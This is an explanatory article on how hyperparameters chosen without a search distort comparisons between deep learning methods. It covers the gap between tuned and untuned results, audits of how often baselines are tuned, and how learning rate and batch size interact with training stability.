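# Hyperparameters chosen without a search in deep learning evaluations, and how far the reported comparisons can be trusted

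## What a comparison between two trained models claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Before training begins, someone must supply the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as how far to move the weights at each step and when to stop.

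Much of the evidence in deep learning comes from comparing a new method with an existing one, the baseline. Researchers often run these comparisons with hyperparameters they fixed without trying any others. A trained network's score depends on both the method and the hyperparameters, so a two-point lead doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the method.

### How a network is trained

A loss function turns the distance between the network's predictions and the right answers into one number, and lower is better. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the slope of the loss: whether raising that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The training procedure moves each weight a little way downhill. In the simplest version, gradient descent, the step is

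$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{gradient}$$

With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, a very common one, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight.

Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step would be slow, so each step uses only a batch of them. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a training set of 1,000 examples is split into batches of 50, so one epoch takes 20 steps.

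Four hyperparameters recur below. The learning rate scales every step. The batch size is the number of examples used to compute each step. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) describes it, for plain gradient descent, as shrinking the current weights slightly and then taking the normal step. The number of epochs sets how long training lasts. A configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values. Two runs with the same configuration can still end with different scores, because training involves random choices (the starting weights, the order of the examples) that depend on a number called the seed.

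A network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between configurations, and a test set for the final score. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole process as two loops. The inner loop is training, which finds the weights. The outer loop, called the search or tuning, runs training with several configurations and keeps the one that does best on data not used for training. Each run in the outer loop is a trial.

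Choosing a configuration by its test score makes the test set slightly less reliable, because the choice then fits the quirks of those particular examples. The same happens with validation sets, and Google's *Datasets*, a page from an introductory course, says that both kinds "wear out" with repeated use. *EvE* (2026), a paper proposing an alternative to Adam, reports results at the learning rate with the best test score out of five, then checks what would have changed if validation scores from the same runs had been used instead. On two of three tasks, EvE's own rate and result stayed the same. On the third, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, two of the paper's statements held only with the test-based choice, including the statement that EvE's best learning rate there is a hundred times the baselines'.

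### What counts as arbitrary selection

Arbitrary selection means fixing a hyperparameter without trying alternatives for the method and task. The value may be a software default, a number copied from an earlier paper, a round number, or the largest batch size that fits in memory. The term refers only to how someone chose the value. A learning rate of 0.001 chosen this way may be the best one available, but nobody can know that without a search.

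A hyperparameter choice is not arbitrary if researchers searched on validation data for this method and task, or if they fixed the value after an experiment showed that changing it hardly affects the comparison. A default that someone has tested on similar tasks is a borderline case.

Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, say that software packages often set their defaults in an ad hoc way. They propose evaluating many configurations on many datasets and using the one with the lowest average (or median) error as the default. They did this for six standard algorithms, none of them a neural network, on 38 datasets. A default chosen this way is supported by evidence about average performance across tasks, but results on any single task can differ greatly from that average.

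In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse a shared configuration performs than one chosen for each workload, which is roughly a model together with its dataset. For each of four optimizers, they drew 100 configurations and ran every one on eight workloads. They then picked the configuration whose worst result across the eight was least bad. For the optimizer NadamW, this compromise was still 16.9% worse on one workload than the best configuration for that workload. For the optimizer Heavy Ball, it was 23.9% worse. (Each configuration was run only once, so lucky seeds probably inflate these numbers somewhat.) Testing also supports a default only for the method it was tested with. Someone who takes a baseline's well-tested learning rate and uses it for a new method has chosen the new method's learning rate arbitrarily.

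### Four claims that one table can carry

In a hypothetical example, two methods, A and B, have one hyperparameter, the learning rate, which can take only three values. Scores are accuracies in percent, averaged over enough seeds to remove the effect of chance.

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 84 | 80 | +4 |
| 0.003 | 85 | 82 | +3 |
| 0.01 | 83 | 86 | −3 |

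**A beats B at these exact settings.** At 0.001 this is true, by four points, but the claim covers only that row. *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind and labels it as such. It compares three ways of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter language model, all at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ that the researchers fixed beforehand, without tuning any of them. The paper keeps these results separate from its main comparison, which uses a shared grid of rates. In the fixed-rate runs, one of the paper's own methods diverged on two of five seeds on a question-answering task. From those runs alone, nobody could tell whether the method was unstable or the rate was too high for it.

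The claim that **A's best configuration beats B's best** is false in the invented table, where B reaches 86 and A only 85. To test such a claim, a researcher has to pick the configuration separately for each method, as *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (2026) does when it compares optimizers on small mathematical test problems. It chooses from three learning rates, spaced a factor of ten apart, so "best" means the best of those three.

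**A beats B for a given tuning budget.** The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, used to tune one method. Suppose a user can run only one trial and picks the rate at random. A then averages 84 and B about 82.7. If the user tries two different rates and keeps the better result, the methods tie at about 84.7. With all three rates, B wins by a point. Teja S and colleagues illustrate the same situation with two hypothetical optimizers. E has the better optimum, but it is narrow, while F does nearly as well over a wide range and is the better choice for anyone who can run only a few trials. In their view, comparing only the best scores amounts to a benchmark for people with an infinite budget.

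A paper that makes a claim of this kind needs to state the budget and the search space, meaning which hyperparameters vary and over what range. Dahl and colleagues gave the same optimizer 20 trials in a narrow range and 20 in a broad one, and got better results from the narrow range. Cooper and colleagues show that two search spaces can lead to opposite conclusions about which method is better. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimizers, calls for equal computational budgets, especially when one method has more hyperparameters than the other.

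**A beats B as shipped.** If A's software default is 0.003 and B's is 0.001, A wins by five points, 85 to 80. This is the claim that matters to a user who will never tune anything. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) tested it with fifteen optimizers. Their "one-shot" budget was a single run with the defaults that each optimizer's inventors proposed, where such defaults existed. The larger budgets were 25, 50 and 75 tuning runs. Trying several optimizers at their defaults and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning one of them.

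A therefore wins by four, loses by one, ties, and wins by five on the same six numbers, without contradiction. A problem arises when a paper measures the first claim but states the second in its abstract.

Even the name of a method can refer to several different procedures. Adam has a small constant, ε, that its inventors added to prevent division by zero and that some researchers now tune. Schmidt and colleagues treat Adam with only the learning rate tuned and Adam with everything tuned as two different optimizers. Dahl and colleagues go further and count the whole tuning protocol, including the search space, as part of the method. On that view, researchers can compare one fully specified version of Adam with one fully specified version of a rival, but not the two methods in general. This seems right, though few abstracts describe their comparisons this way, and doing so makes sentences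 clumsy.

### The shortfall identity

The first two claims differ by an amount that simple algebra makes exact. Let $A^*$ be the best score that method A can attain on the task, within some agreed search space, and $A_u$ its score at the configuration somebody actually used. A's shortfall is the distance between them, and B's is the same for B:

$$s_A = A^* - A_u, \qquad s_B = B^* - B_u$$

Substituting $A_u = A^* - s_A$ and $B_u = B^* - s_B$ into the observed gap gives

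$$A_u - B_u = (A^* - B^*) + (s_B - s_A)$$

A method's shortfall is how far its score under the chosen configuration falls below its best score. If higher scores are better, the observed gap between A and B is A's best minus B's best, plus B's shortfall minus A's shortfall. The difference in best scores comes from the methods. The difference in shortfalls measures how much worse the chosen configuration suited B than A, but it is counted as part of A's advantage.

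In the invented table, at a learning rate of 0.001, A scores 1 point below its best of 85 and B scores 6 points below its best of 86. The untuned gap, which is the difference at a shared or unsearched configuration, is therefore (85 − 86) + (6 − 1) = +4, so A appears four points better although its best score is one point worse. The tuned gap, which compares each method at the best configuration found for it, is −1, and this value does not appear in any row of the table. Giving both methods the same learning rate removes the second bracket only if the two shortfalls are equal.

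In *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a larger one, using either every position in the text (dense) or only the 5% of positions where the two models' predictions differed most (selective). On GSM8K, the dense version led by 10.1 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and by 5.1 points at half that rate. The gap was wider at the higher rate because the selective version scored 6.7 points lower there than at the lower rate, while the dense version scored only 1.8 points lower. The scores come from the test set and there was no validation set for choosing a rate, so both gaps are untuned, and Zhu does not present the 5.1-point gap as a tuned result.

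The shortfall of a default configuration can be measured, at least roughly, as its error on a dataset minus the error of the best configuration on that dataset. Probst and colleagues call this the algorithm's tunability. *On the Tunability of Random Survival Forests Model for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applies the same formula to models that predict when machines will fail. A search finds only the best configuration among those it tried, so the gap between two tuned models still includes any shortfalls the search did not remove.

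To show that A is better, it is enough to show that B's shortfall is smaller than the observed gap, however carelessly A was set up. A's shortfall cannot be negative, so A's best score exceeds B's by at least the observed gap minus B's shortfall. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which proposes a new way of training language models to reason, ran two baselines at six learning rates and found that the rate in its main experiments was the best, or tied for best, for both. No rate lifted either baseline above about 35% accuracy, well below the new method. The check used one seed and varied only the learning rate, so it bounds just that part of the baselines' shortfall.

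### Which hyperparameters need a search of their own

Searching over everything is rarely affordable. A vocabulary for deciding what to search comes from Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, and the chapter that sets it out is Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*. It sorts hyperparameters by the part they play in a particular experiment:

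- A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. In a comparison of two methods, it is the choice of method.
- A nuisance hyperparameter is of no interest in itself, but the experimenter has to optimize over it to compare the scientific values fairly.
- A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, and the conclusion may not hold for other values.

The playbook gives the example of testing whether a network with more hidden layers has a lower validation error. The number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best rate generally changes with the architecture. The activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input) can be fixed if earlier experiments showed that the best choice does not depend on depth, or if the experimenter accepts a conclusion that holds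 only for that function. In another experiment, the activation function could be the scientific hyperparameter.

The identity explains why a nuisance hyperparameter needs tuning separately for each method. Holding it at one value leaves $s_B - s_A$ in the result, while a separate search for each method pushes both shortfalls towards zero. Tuning it for only one method shrinks that method's shortfall and leaves the other's unchanged, which shifts the measured gap in favour of the tuned method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point by calling a baseline an experimental control that needs tuning with comparable care.

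Sharing a hyperparameter value between optimizers may not even be meaningful. Adam and Nesterov momentum (an older optimizer that accumulates past gradients) both have a learning rate, but the playbook treats the two as different hyperparameters with the same name, because the ranges that work well typically differ by several orders of magnitude. It recommends running one study per optimizer, each searching that optimizer's own hyperparameters, and then comparing the best trial from each.

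Each nuisance hyperparameter added to a search makes the same number of trials cover the search space more sparsely, which can leave one method less well tuned than the other. The playbook therefore advises fixing a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat on the conclusion is less of a burden than the search would be. It warns that fixing does the most harm when the hyperparameter interacts strongly with what is being studied. For example, the best weight decay strength typically depends on model size, so fixing it can distort a comparison of sizes. The playbook assumes by default that the learning rate and the optimizer's other settings need separate tuning, unless there is strong evidence that they do not interact with the comparison or there is no compute left to tune them.

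## How researchers choose their settings in practice

Tuning every method separately takes many training runs, but researchers can choose values in ways that require fewer. Several groups have studied how common these alternatives are. Some asked authors what they did and others read the published papers, and the two approaches produced rather different results.

### Where the values come from

The usual routes to a value are these:

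- Some researchers leave the software library's default in place, which takes no effort. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024), a review of 99 papers that use neural networks to predict how well software performs under different options, gives saving time and limited resources as likely reasons.
- Others copy the values from an earlier paper. This saves a search and makes the new results look comparable with the old ones.
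- Many adjust by hand: they train, look at the score, change something and train again. This counts as a search if they compare scores on validation data, though nobody else can repeat it exactly.
- A round or familiar number is another easy choice. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, searched over many hyperparameters but fixed the dropout rates, which set how many units training switches off at random. They used the well-known values of 0.5 for hidden units and 0.2 for inputs. They had only 25 trials per method, and fixing these values meant that fewer trials failed badly.
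- For the batch size, people often take the largest that fits in memory, because bigger batches use the hardware more fully and finish an epoch sooner.
- For the number of epochs, they often take what the compute budget allows, since the cost of a run grows in proportion.

Researchers choose widely different values even for very similar tasks. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) tabulated ten papers on instruction tuning, which trains a language model on instructions paired with good responses. All ten trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 examples, but learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch sizes from 8 to 128, and epochs from 3 to 15. With 1,000 examples, three epochs take about 24 steps at a batch size of 128 and 375 steps at a batch size of 8. According to Moon and colleagues, most such studies give no adequate reason for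 their values.

Seven of the ten papers stopped after three epochs. When Moon and colleagues trained the model, three epochs did clearly worse than fifteen, so the popular choice looks more like a habit than a result of testing. They also compared two datasets, LIMA and Alpaca-Longest, under sixteen configurations, and they list five that made Alpaca-Longest look better and two that made LIMA look better. At the best configurations they tried, Alpaca-Longest was arguably ahead, as the paper that introduced it had reported after training for fifteen epochs.

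### Why people skip the search

The obvious reason to skip a search is the computation it requires. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 experiments on predicting which parts of a program contain defects. The median experiment had five learning algorithms and ten datasets, so a separate search of 50 trials for every pairing would take 2,500 training runs. That many runs would be quick for small classifiers but impractical for large language models.

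Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 practitioners, 14 of them academics, and surveyed 71. Nearly all the survey participants (97%) tuned to improve performance, but most also wanted to save computation (77%), save themselves effort (76%) or understand their model better (69%). To understand their model, they mainly tuned by hand, since they could learn about it by changing one value and watching what happened.

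Some researchers chose a tuning method for social reasons. Two of the academics chose grid search, which tries every combination from fixed lists of values, over Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to pick the next trial. They thought Bayesian optimization was uncommon in their field and that they would have to explain it in the paper. Another academic tuned by hand because they felt that their community did not value extensive searches. Habits also differed between research groups, with one commonly tuning by hand and another mostly using Bayesian optimization.

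*Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon*, an article from the Quebec AI institute Mila, lists three reasons the institute's researchers gave for avoiding automated search. They found the tools too complicated, they lacked compute, and they believed they could do better by hand. The article does not report how many researchers gave each reason, and its purpose is to introduce Mila's own search tool. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that tuning by hand beats advanced search methods.

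### What authors report

For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) sent a questionnaire to researchers with papers at these two leading machine learning conferences. The response rates were 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR. According to Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, researchers reported tuning in 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers. Almost half of those who tuned did it by hand, and most of the others used grid search. Only 7% of the NeurIPS papers and 6% of the ICLR papers used anything other than hand tuning, grid search or random search. Papers typically had about four baselines, and most respondents said they had tuned them.

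The searches were small, typically covering three to five hyperparameters in fewer than 50 training runs. A full grid within that limit has room for three values of each of three hyperparameters, or two values of each of five. Researchers who ran such a grid can truthfully say they tuned and still fall well short of the performance that better settings would give.

### What the papers document

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a large language model. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices alongside them, and a hyperparameter called the rank sets their size. Many papers propose improved versions and compare them with the original. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, collected 64 of these papers, 54 of them from major conferences and journals, and checked whether the authors had tuned the original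 LoRA. In 46 papers they had not tuned its learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Most compared several ranks, perhaps because the rank determines how many weights LoRA trains, and training few weights is its main attraction.

These numbers depend on the counting rules. Lee and colleagues counted a learning rate as tuned only if the authors tried at least three values for the baseline. They therefore counted two papers that tried only two settings as untuned, along with any paper that tuned only on a smaller model of a different type. The rules were otherwise lenient, since tuning on a single combination of model and task was enough. Many of the papers that tuned reported only the final best score, so readers cannot tell whether the range tested included each method's best learning rate.

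Two other groups recorded what papers disclose about the authors' own method and about the baselines. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) covers 56 papers from leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019) gives counts for 50 papers from 2018 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

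| What the paper gives | Own method | Baselines | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter values | 90% | 60% | Pineau and Sinha |
| Any discussion of tuning | 73% | 22% | Mukhtar and colleagues |
| Ranges searched | 25% | 6% | Mukhtar and colleagues |
| Best values found | 7% | 0% | Mukhtar and colleagues |

Every row favours the authors' own method. The reinforcement learning papers usually give the hyperparameter values, but only 20% specify how the authors chose them. Mukhtar and colleagues also looked for tuning code in the fault prediction papers' repositories and found it in about five of the 36 that worked. Some authors described a grid search but did not share the code. The shared model code often contained fixed values instead, which could be the last ones the authors had tried.

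Reviews in neighbouring fields give less direct evidence. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* reports manual tuning in 63 of the 99 papers it covers and grid search in about a quarter. Destefanis and colleagues scored the 101 experiments they reviewed against 27 yes-or-no criteria for reproducibility, and the median experiment met about half of them. Only two of the criteria concern hyperparameters, so the score reveals little about tuning. Their finding on validation is more relevant, because 24 of the experiments never tested a model on unseen data, which left the experimenters no sound basis for choosing between configurations.

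### Why the two kinds of count differ

Most surveyed authors say they tuned their baselines, but 78% of the fault prediction papers do not mention baseline tuning, and only 18 of the 64 LoRA papers (28%) meet the test for a tuned learning rate. Differences between fields may explain part of this gap, since nobody has surveyed and audited the same set of papers.

Non-response could explain much of the gap between the survey and the audits, because authors who tune carefully may be more willing to answer questions about tuning. If "most" means just over half of the respondents, and none of the NeurIPS authors who did not respond tuned their baselines, the true share would be about 18%, lower than either audit figure. This extreme case is unlikely, but the survey cannot rule it out.

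Researchers also use "tuned" to mean different things. An author who tried two learning rates by hand may well report tuning on a questionnaire, while Lee and colleagues would count the same work as untuned. Mukhtar and colleagues point out that some authors may copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the baselines, so they have no tuning of their own to document.

Finally, authors may tune a baseline without reporting it, which an auditor cannot distinguish from not tuning. Mukhtar and colleagues accept that they cannot know what the authors did, but find the omission odd because tuning several baselines on several datasets can take days or weeks. They suggest that authors may sometimes put great effort into tuning their own model and much less into the baselines. This seems the more likely explanation for papers that describe tuning their own model in detail but never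 mention tuning the baselines, though it is weaker for papers that say little about tuning of any kind.

Audits can also overstate tuning, because a paper that mentions it in one sentence counts as discussing it, even if the authors tried only a few values. The survey has the same weakness, since nobody checked the answers against code or logs. Both methods are therefore much better at showing whether any tuning took place than whether it was enough.

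### Skill and preference in hand tuning

Much tuning is done by hand, so the result depends partly on who does it. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune an image classifier within two hours, all using the same network, data, hardware and seed. Participants could set 15 hyperparameters, 11 of which started at default values. The researchers did not identify the dataset or network, so participants could not look up values that had worked for others. The participants tried 463 configurations in total. The researchers then trained each person's final choice ten times with different seeds and measured its accuracy on 500 test images.

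Participants with more months of deep learning experience tended to reach higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.60, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly). They also needed fewer trials to reach a given accuracy. Most of them began with the defaults and built on those, and everyone who began that way ended above 50% accuracy. The eight novices tended to change the optional hyperparameters straight away and mostly described their choices as guesses. Even among the 11 experts, who had more than nine months of experience, final accuracy could differ by 5%.

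This is a small study with one network and one dataset, and months of experience may be a proxy for something else, such as programming skill. Still, if two experts can tune the same network and end up 5% apart, a lead of that size between two hand-tuned methods may be due to the people who tuned them.

The person tuning is also rarely neutral. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2013 that people may be more skilful at tuning methods they know, and that a conflict of interest may lead them to choose better hyperparameters for methods they prefer. Either effect would widen the reported lead of the researchers' own method. The user study did not test this, because its participants tuned only one network and had no method of their own to promote. The imbalance in the table above fits the warning, but it would also appear if researchers tuned both their own method and the baselines but reported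 only the tuning of their own.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried 25 randomly drawn configurations for each of their eight methods, but they still had to use judgement in choosing the search spaces. These differed slightly between methods because the methods used different activation functions, and a starting value that helps with one function can prevent any learning with another.

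## Setting the learning rate and batch size

When only a few trials are possible, tuning the learning rate is usually the best use of them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that initializes the small matrices differently. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy on mathematics problems was at most 16.1% across three batch sizes. Tuning the learning rate raised it to about 20.6% at each batch size. The learning rate matters this much because training fails above a certain limit and is very slow far below it, and the limit differs between methods.

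### The stability limit

Consider a loss with a single weight, $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. Its minimum is at zero, and $h$ is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. The gradient is $hw$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w$$

Each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta h$. The weight approaches zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate must be positive and below $2/h$. For $h = 100$ the limit is 0.02. Starting from a weight of 1:

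| Learning rate | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | Still at 0.61 after 50 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.005 after 50 steps |
| 0.01 | 0 | Reaches the minimum in one step |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | Jumps from side to side, within 0.005 of zero after 50 steps |
| 0.02 | −1 | Alternates between 1 and −1 forever |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | Jumps from side to side, 117 away from zero after 50 steps |

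A real network has many weights, and the curvature differs between directions. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, and the flattest takes longest to train. If the loss above also had a direction with curvature 1, a rate of 0.01 would bring that weight only 1% closer to the minimum per step, and halving the distance would take 69 steps. Raising the rate above 0.02 to speed this up would make training diverge in the steep direction. For a loss like this, according to Lee and colleagues, an efficient rate lies between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature.

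A learning rate that is too small produces a smooth loss curve that is still falling when training stops. Such a run looks normal, so it is easy to mistake a low rate for a slow method. A rate that is too large produces a jagged curve with spikes, and the loss may level off too high or grow until the numbers overflow. Setting the rate too high often does more harm than setting it too low. With ordinary LoRA and a batch size of 16, Lee and colleagues got their best accuracy, 20.0%, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A tenth of that rate gave 11.2%, and ten times that rate gave 1.5%.

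A method that changes the curvature or the size of the updates also changes the best learning rate. If the weight above is rewritten as $w = 10v$ and $v$ is trained instead, the model can represent the same functions, but the curvature with respect to $v$ is 10² × 100 = 10,000, and the limit on the learning rate drops from 0.02 to 0.0002. Anyone who kept the old rate would conclude that the rewritten model cannot be trained. Lee and colleagues measured curvature differences of this kind between LoRA variants. The size of the updates matters too. Multiplying the loss by ten makes every gradient ten times larger, so plain gradient descent needs a tenth of the rate, but Adam can keep its rate because it divides each gradient by its typical size.

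### Where the quadratic picture fails

The curvature is constant in the example, but in a real network it changes during training, partly in response to the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, in experiments where every step used the whole training set, the largest curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. The loss fluctuated between steps but kept falling over longer periods, even though $2/\eta$ is the curvature above which gradient descent diverges on a quadratic. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the curvature rises like this only if it starts below the level at which it would settle.

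Language models depart from this picture in other ways. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. They found directions of negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards as at the top of a hill. On a quadratic loss, the weights would diverge along such a direction at any learning rate, because $1 - \eta h$ exceeds 1 when the curvature $h$ is negative, but the real networks trained stably. Noise from small batches also shifts the learning-rate limit away from $2/\lambda$. Many runs stayed close to their estimated limit, but runs with small batches did not, and others moved away from it after a large enough cut in the learning rate. At a peak rate about ten times the estimated limit, training ended with a higher loss.

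Lee and colleagues also cite work in which modern networks performed best at learning rates between $2/\lambda$ and $12/\lambda$, all above the classical limit. A curvature measurement can therefore suggest which of two methods needs the lower rate, but finding the rate itself requires a search.

### Gradient noise and the scaling rules

Each training example gives a slightly different gradient, and a batch averages them. If single-example gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ around the true gradient, the average over $B$ independently drawn examples has variance $\sigma^2/B$. Going from 32 examples to 128 cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the typical error.

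Now suppose the batch grows by a factor $k$ while the amount of data stays the same. There are $k$ times fewer steps, so each has to go $k$ times as far to cover the same ground. For plain gradient descent, multiplying the learning rate by $k$ achieves this, and it leaves the accumulated noise unchanged too:

$$\underbrace{k \cdot \eta^2 \frac{\sigma^2}{B}}_{k \text{ small steps}} = \underbrace{(k\eta)^2 \frac{\sigma^2}{kB}}_{\text{one large step}}$$

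This is the linear scaling rule. It assumes that the gradient barely changes over the $k$ small steps, which stops being true as the steps get longer. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) therefore replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\eta_{\text{max}}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

Here $B_{\text{noise}}$, the gradient noise scale, measures how noisy the gradient is relative to its size. Doubling the batch size $B$ nearly doubles the best learning rate when $B$ is far below $B_{\text{noise}}$, but hardly changes it when $B$ is far above $B_{\text{noise}}$.

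Adam needs a smaller learning-rate adjustment than SGD. When noise makes up most of each gradient, Adam divides its update by roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. A batch $k$ times larger makes this divisor $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller, which lengthens the step by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Multiplying the learning rate by another $\sqrt{k}$ brings the total increase to a factor of $k$. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) tested the linear and square-root rules for Adam on 16 video-game environments, and the square-root rule worked clearly better.

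*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) formally derives the square-root rule, but the derivation also requires the noise to outweigh the gradient. Adam's running average also takes time to reflect a change in batch size, which moves the right learning-rate adjustment back towards the linear rule. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) concludes that no single exponent holds for Adam.

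Measurements support this. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, ran a dense grid search at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) and *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) also report learning-rate sweeps at several batch sizes, as do Lee and colleagues for LoRA and PiSSA.

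| Training | Batch grows by | Best rate grows by | Square-root rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, Adam | 1,024 | about 3 | 32 | Marek and colleagues |
| Language model, 10.4 billion tokens | 8 | 3.2 (fitted) | 2.8 | *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* |
| Language model, Adam, 5 billion tokens | 16 | 10 | 4 | *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* |
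| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 8 | 5.6 | 2.8 | Lee and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning with PiSSA | 8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | Lee and colleagues |

Some of this scatter comes from coarse grids, but a factor of 3 where the rule predicts 32 does not.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, looked for a rule for adjusting the settings of Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of each weight matrix's update across directions, as batch size changes. They tried 216 candidate rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, and the best rule differed between the two. On the language model, once batches reached a million tokens, both of the rules they had derived from theory did worse than leaving every setting unchanged. They attribute this to the right exponent varying between directions within one network, from near a half where noise dominates to near one where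 the curvature is high relative to the noise. A scaling rule is therefore a reasonable way to choose where to centre the next search, but a poor substitute for searching.

### The critical batch size

Larger batches speed up training only up to a point. The critical batch size is the largest batch that still reaches about the same loss from the same amount of data, if the experimenter adjusts the learning rate for it. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes this condition in its definition, so a critical batch size is defined only for a stated method of adjusting the learning rate.

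*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* relates the number of steps $S$ and the amount of data $E$ that a model needs to reach a given loss:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\text{min}}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\text{min}}} - 1\right) = 1, \qquad B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\text{min}}}{S_{\text{min}}}$$

$S_{\text{min}}$ is the fewest steps that could suffice, using very large batches, and $E_{\text{min}}$ is the least data that could suffice, using very small batches. If these are 1,000 steps and 1 billion tokens, the critical batch size is 1 million tokens. Training at that size takes 2,000 steps and 2 billion tokens. Quadrupling the batch size saves only 750 steps and uses another 3 billion tokens.

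Measuring the critical batch size this way takes many full training runs, so some developers have estimated it from the gradient noise scale, which takes less compute. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that this estimate assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction. They measured the critical size more directly on two language models, OLMo 1B and 7B. From a saved point in training, they continued with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each and took the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. The critical size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens, for both models. The noise scale underestimated it by orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then started a run with a small batch and doubled it twice as the critical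 size grew, which saved 43% of the steps and slightly improved the final loss. They set the learning rate at each batch size by the square-root rule without searching for it, so the true critical size may be higher than they measured.

The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law fitted in earlier work, in which the critical size is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47, so doubling the data raises it by about 39%. For 1 billion tokens, the law gives roughly 390,000 tokens per batch. The experimenters used batches 20% smaller than the law's value for safety. The critical size also depends on the optimizer. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon still trains well at batch sizes too large for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, to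 do so.

These figures are hard to compare because each study defines the threshold differently. The formula above sets it where training needs twice the minimum data, while Cai and colleagues set it where the loss is 0.3% above the best in their sweep.

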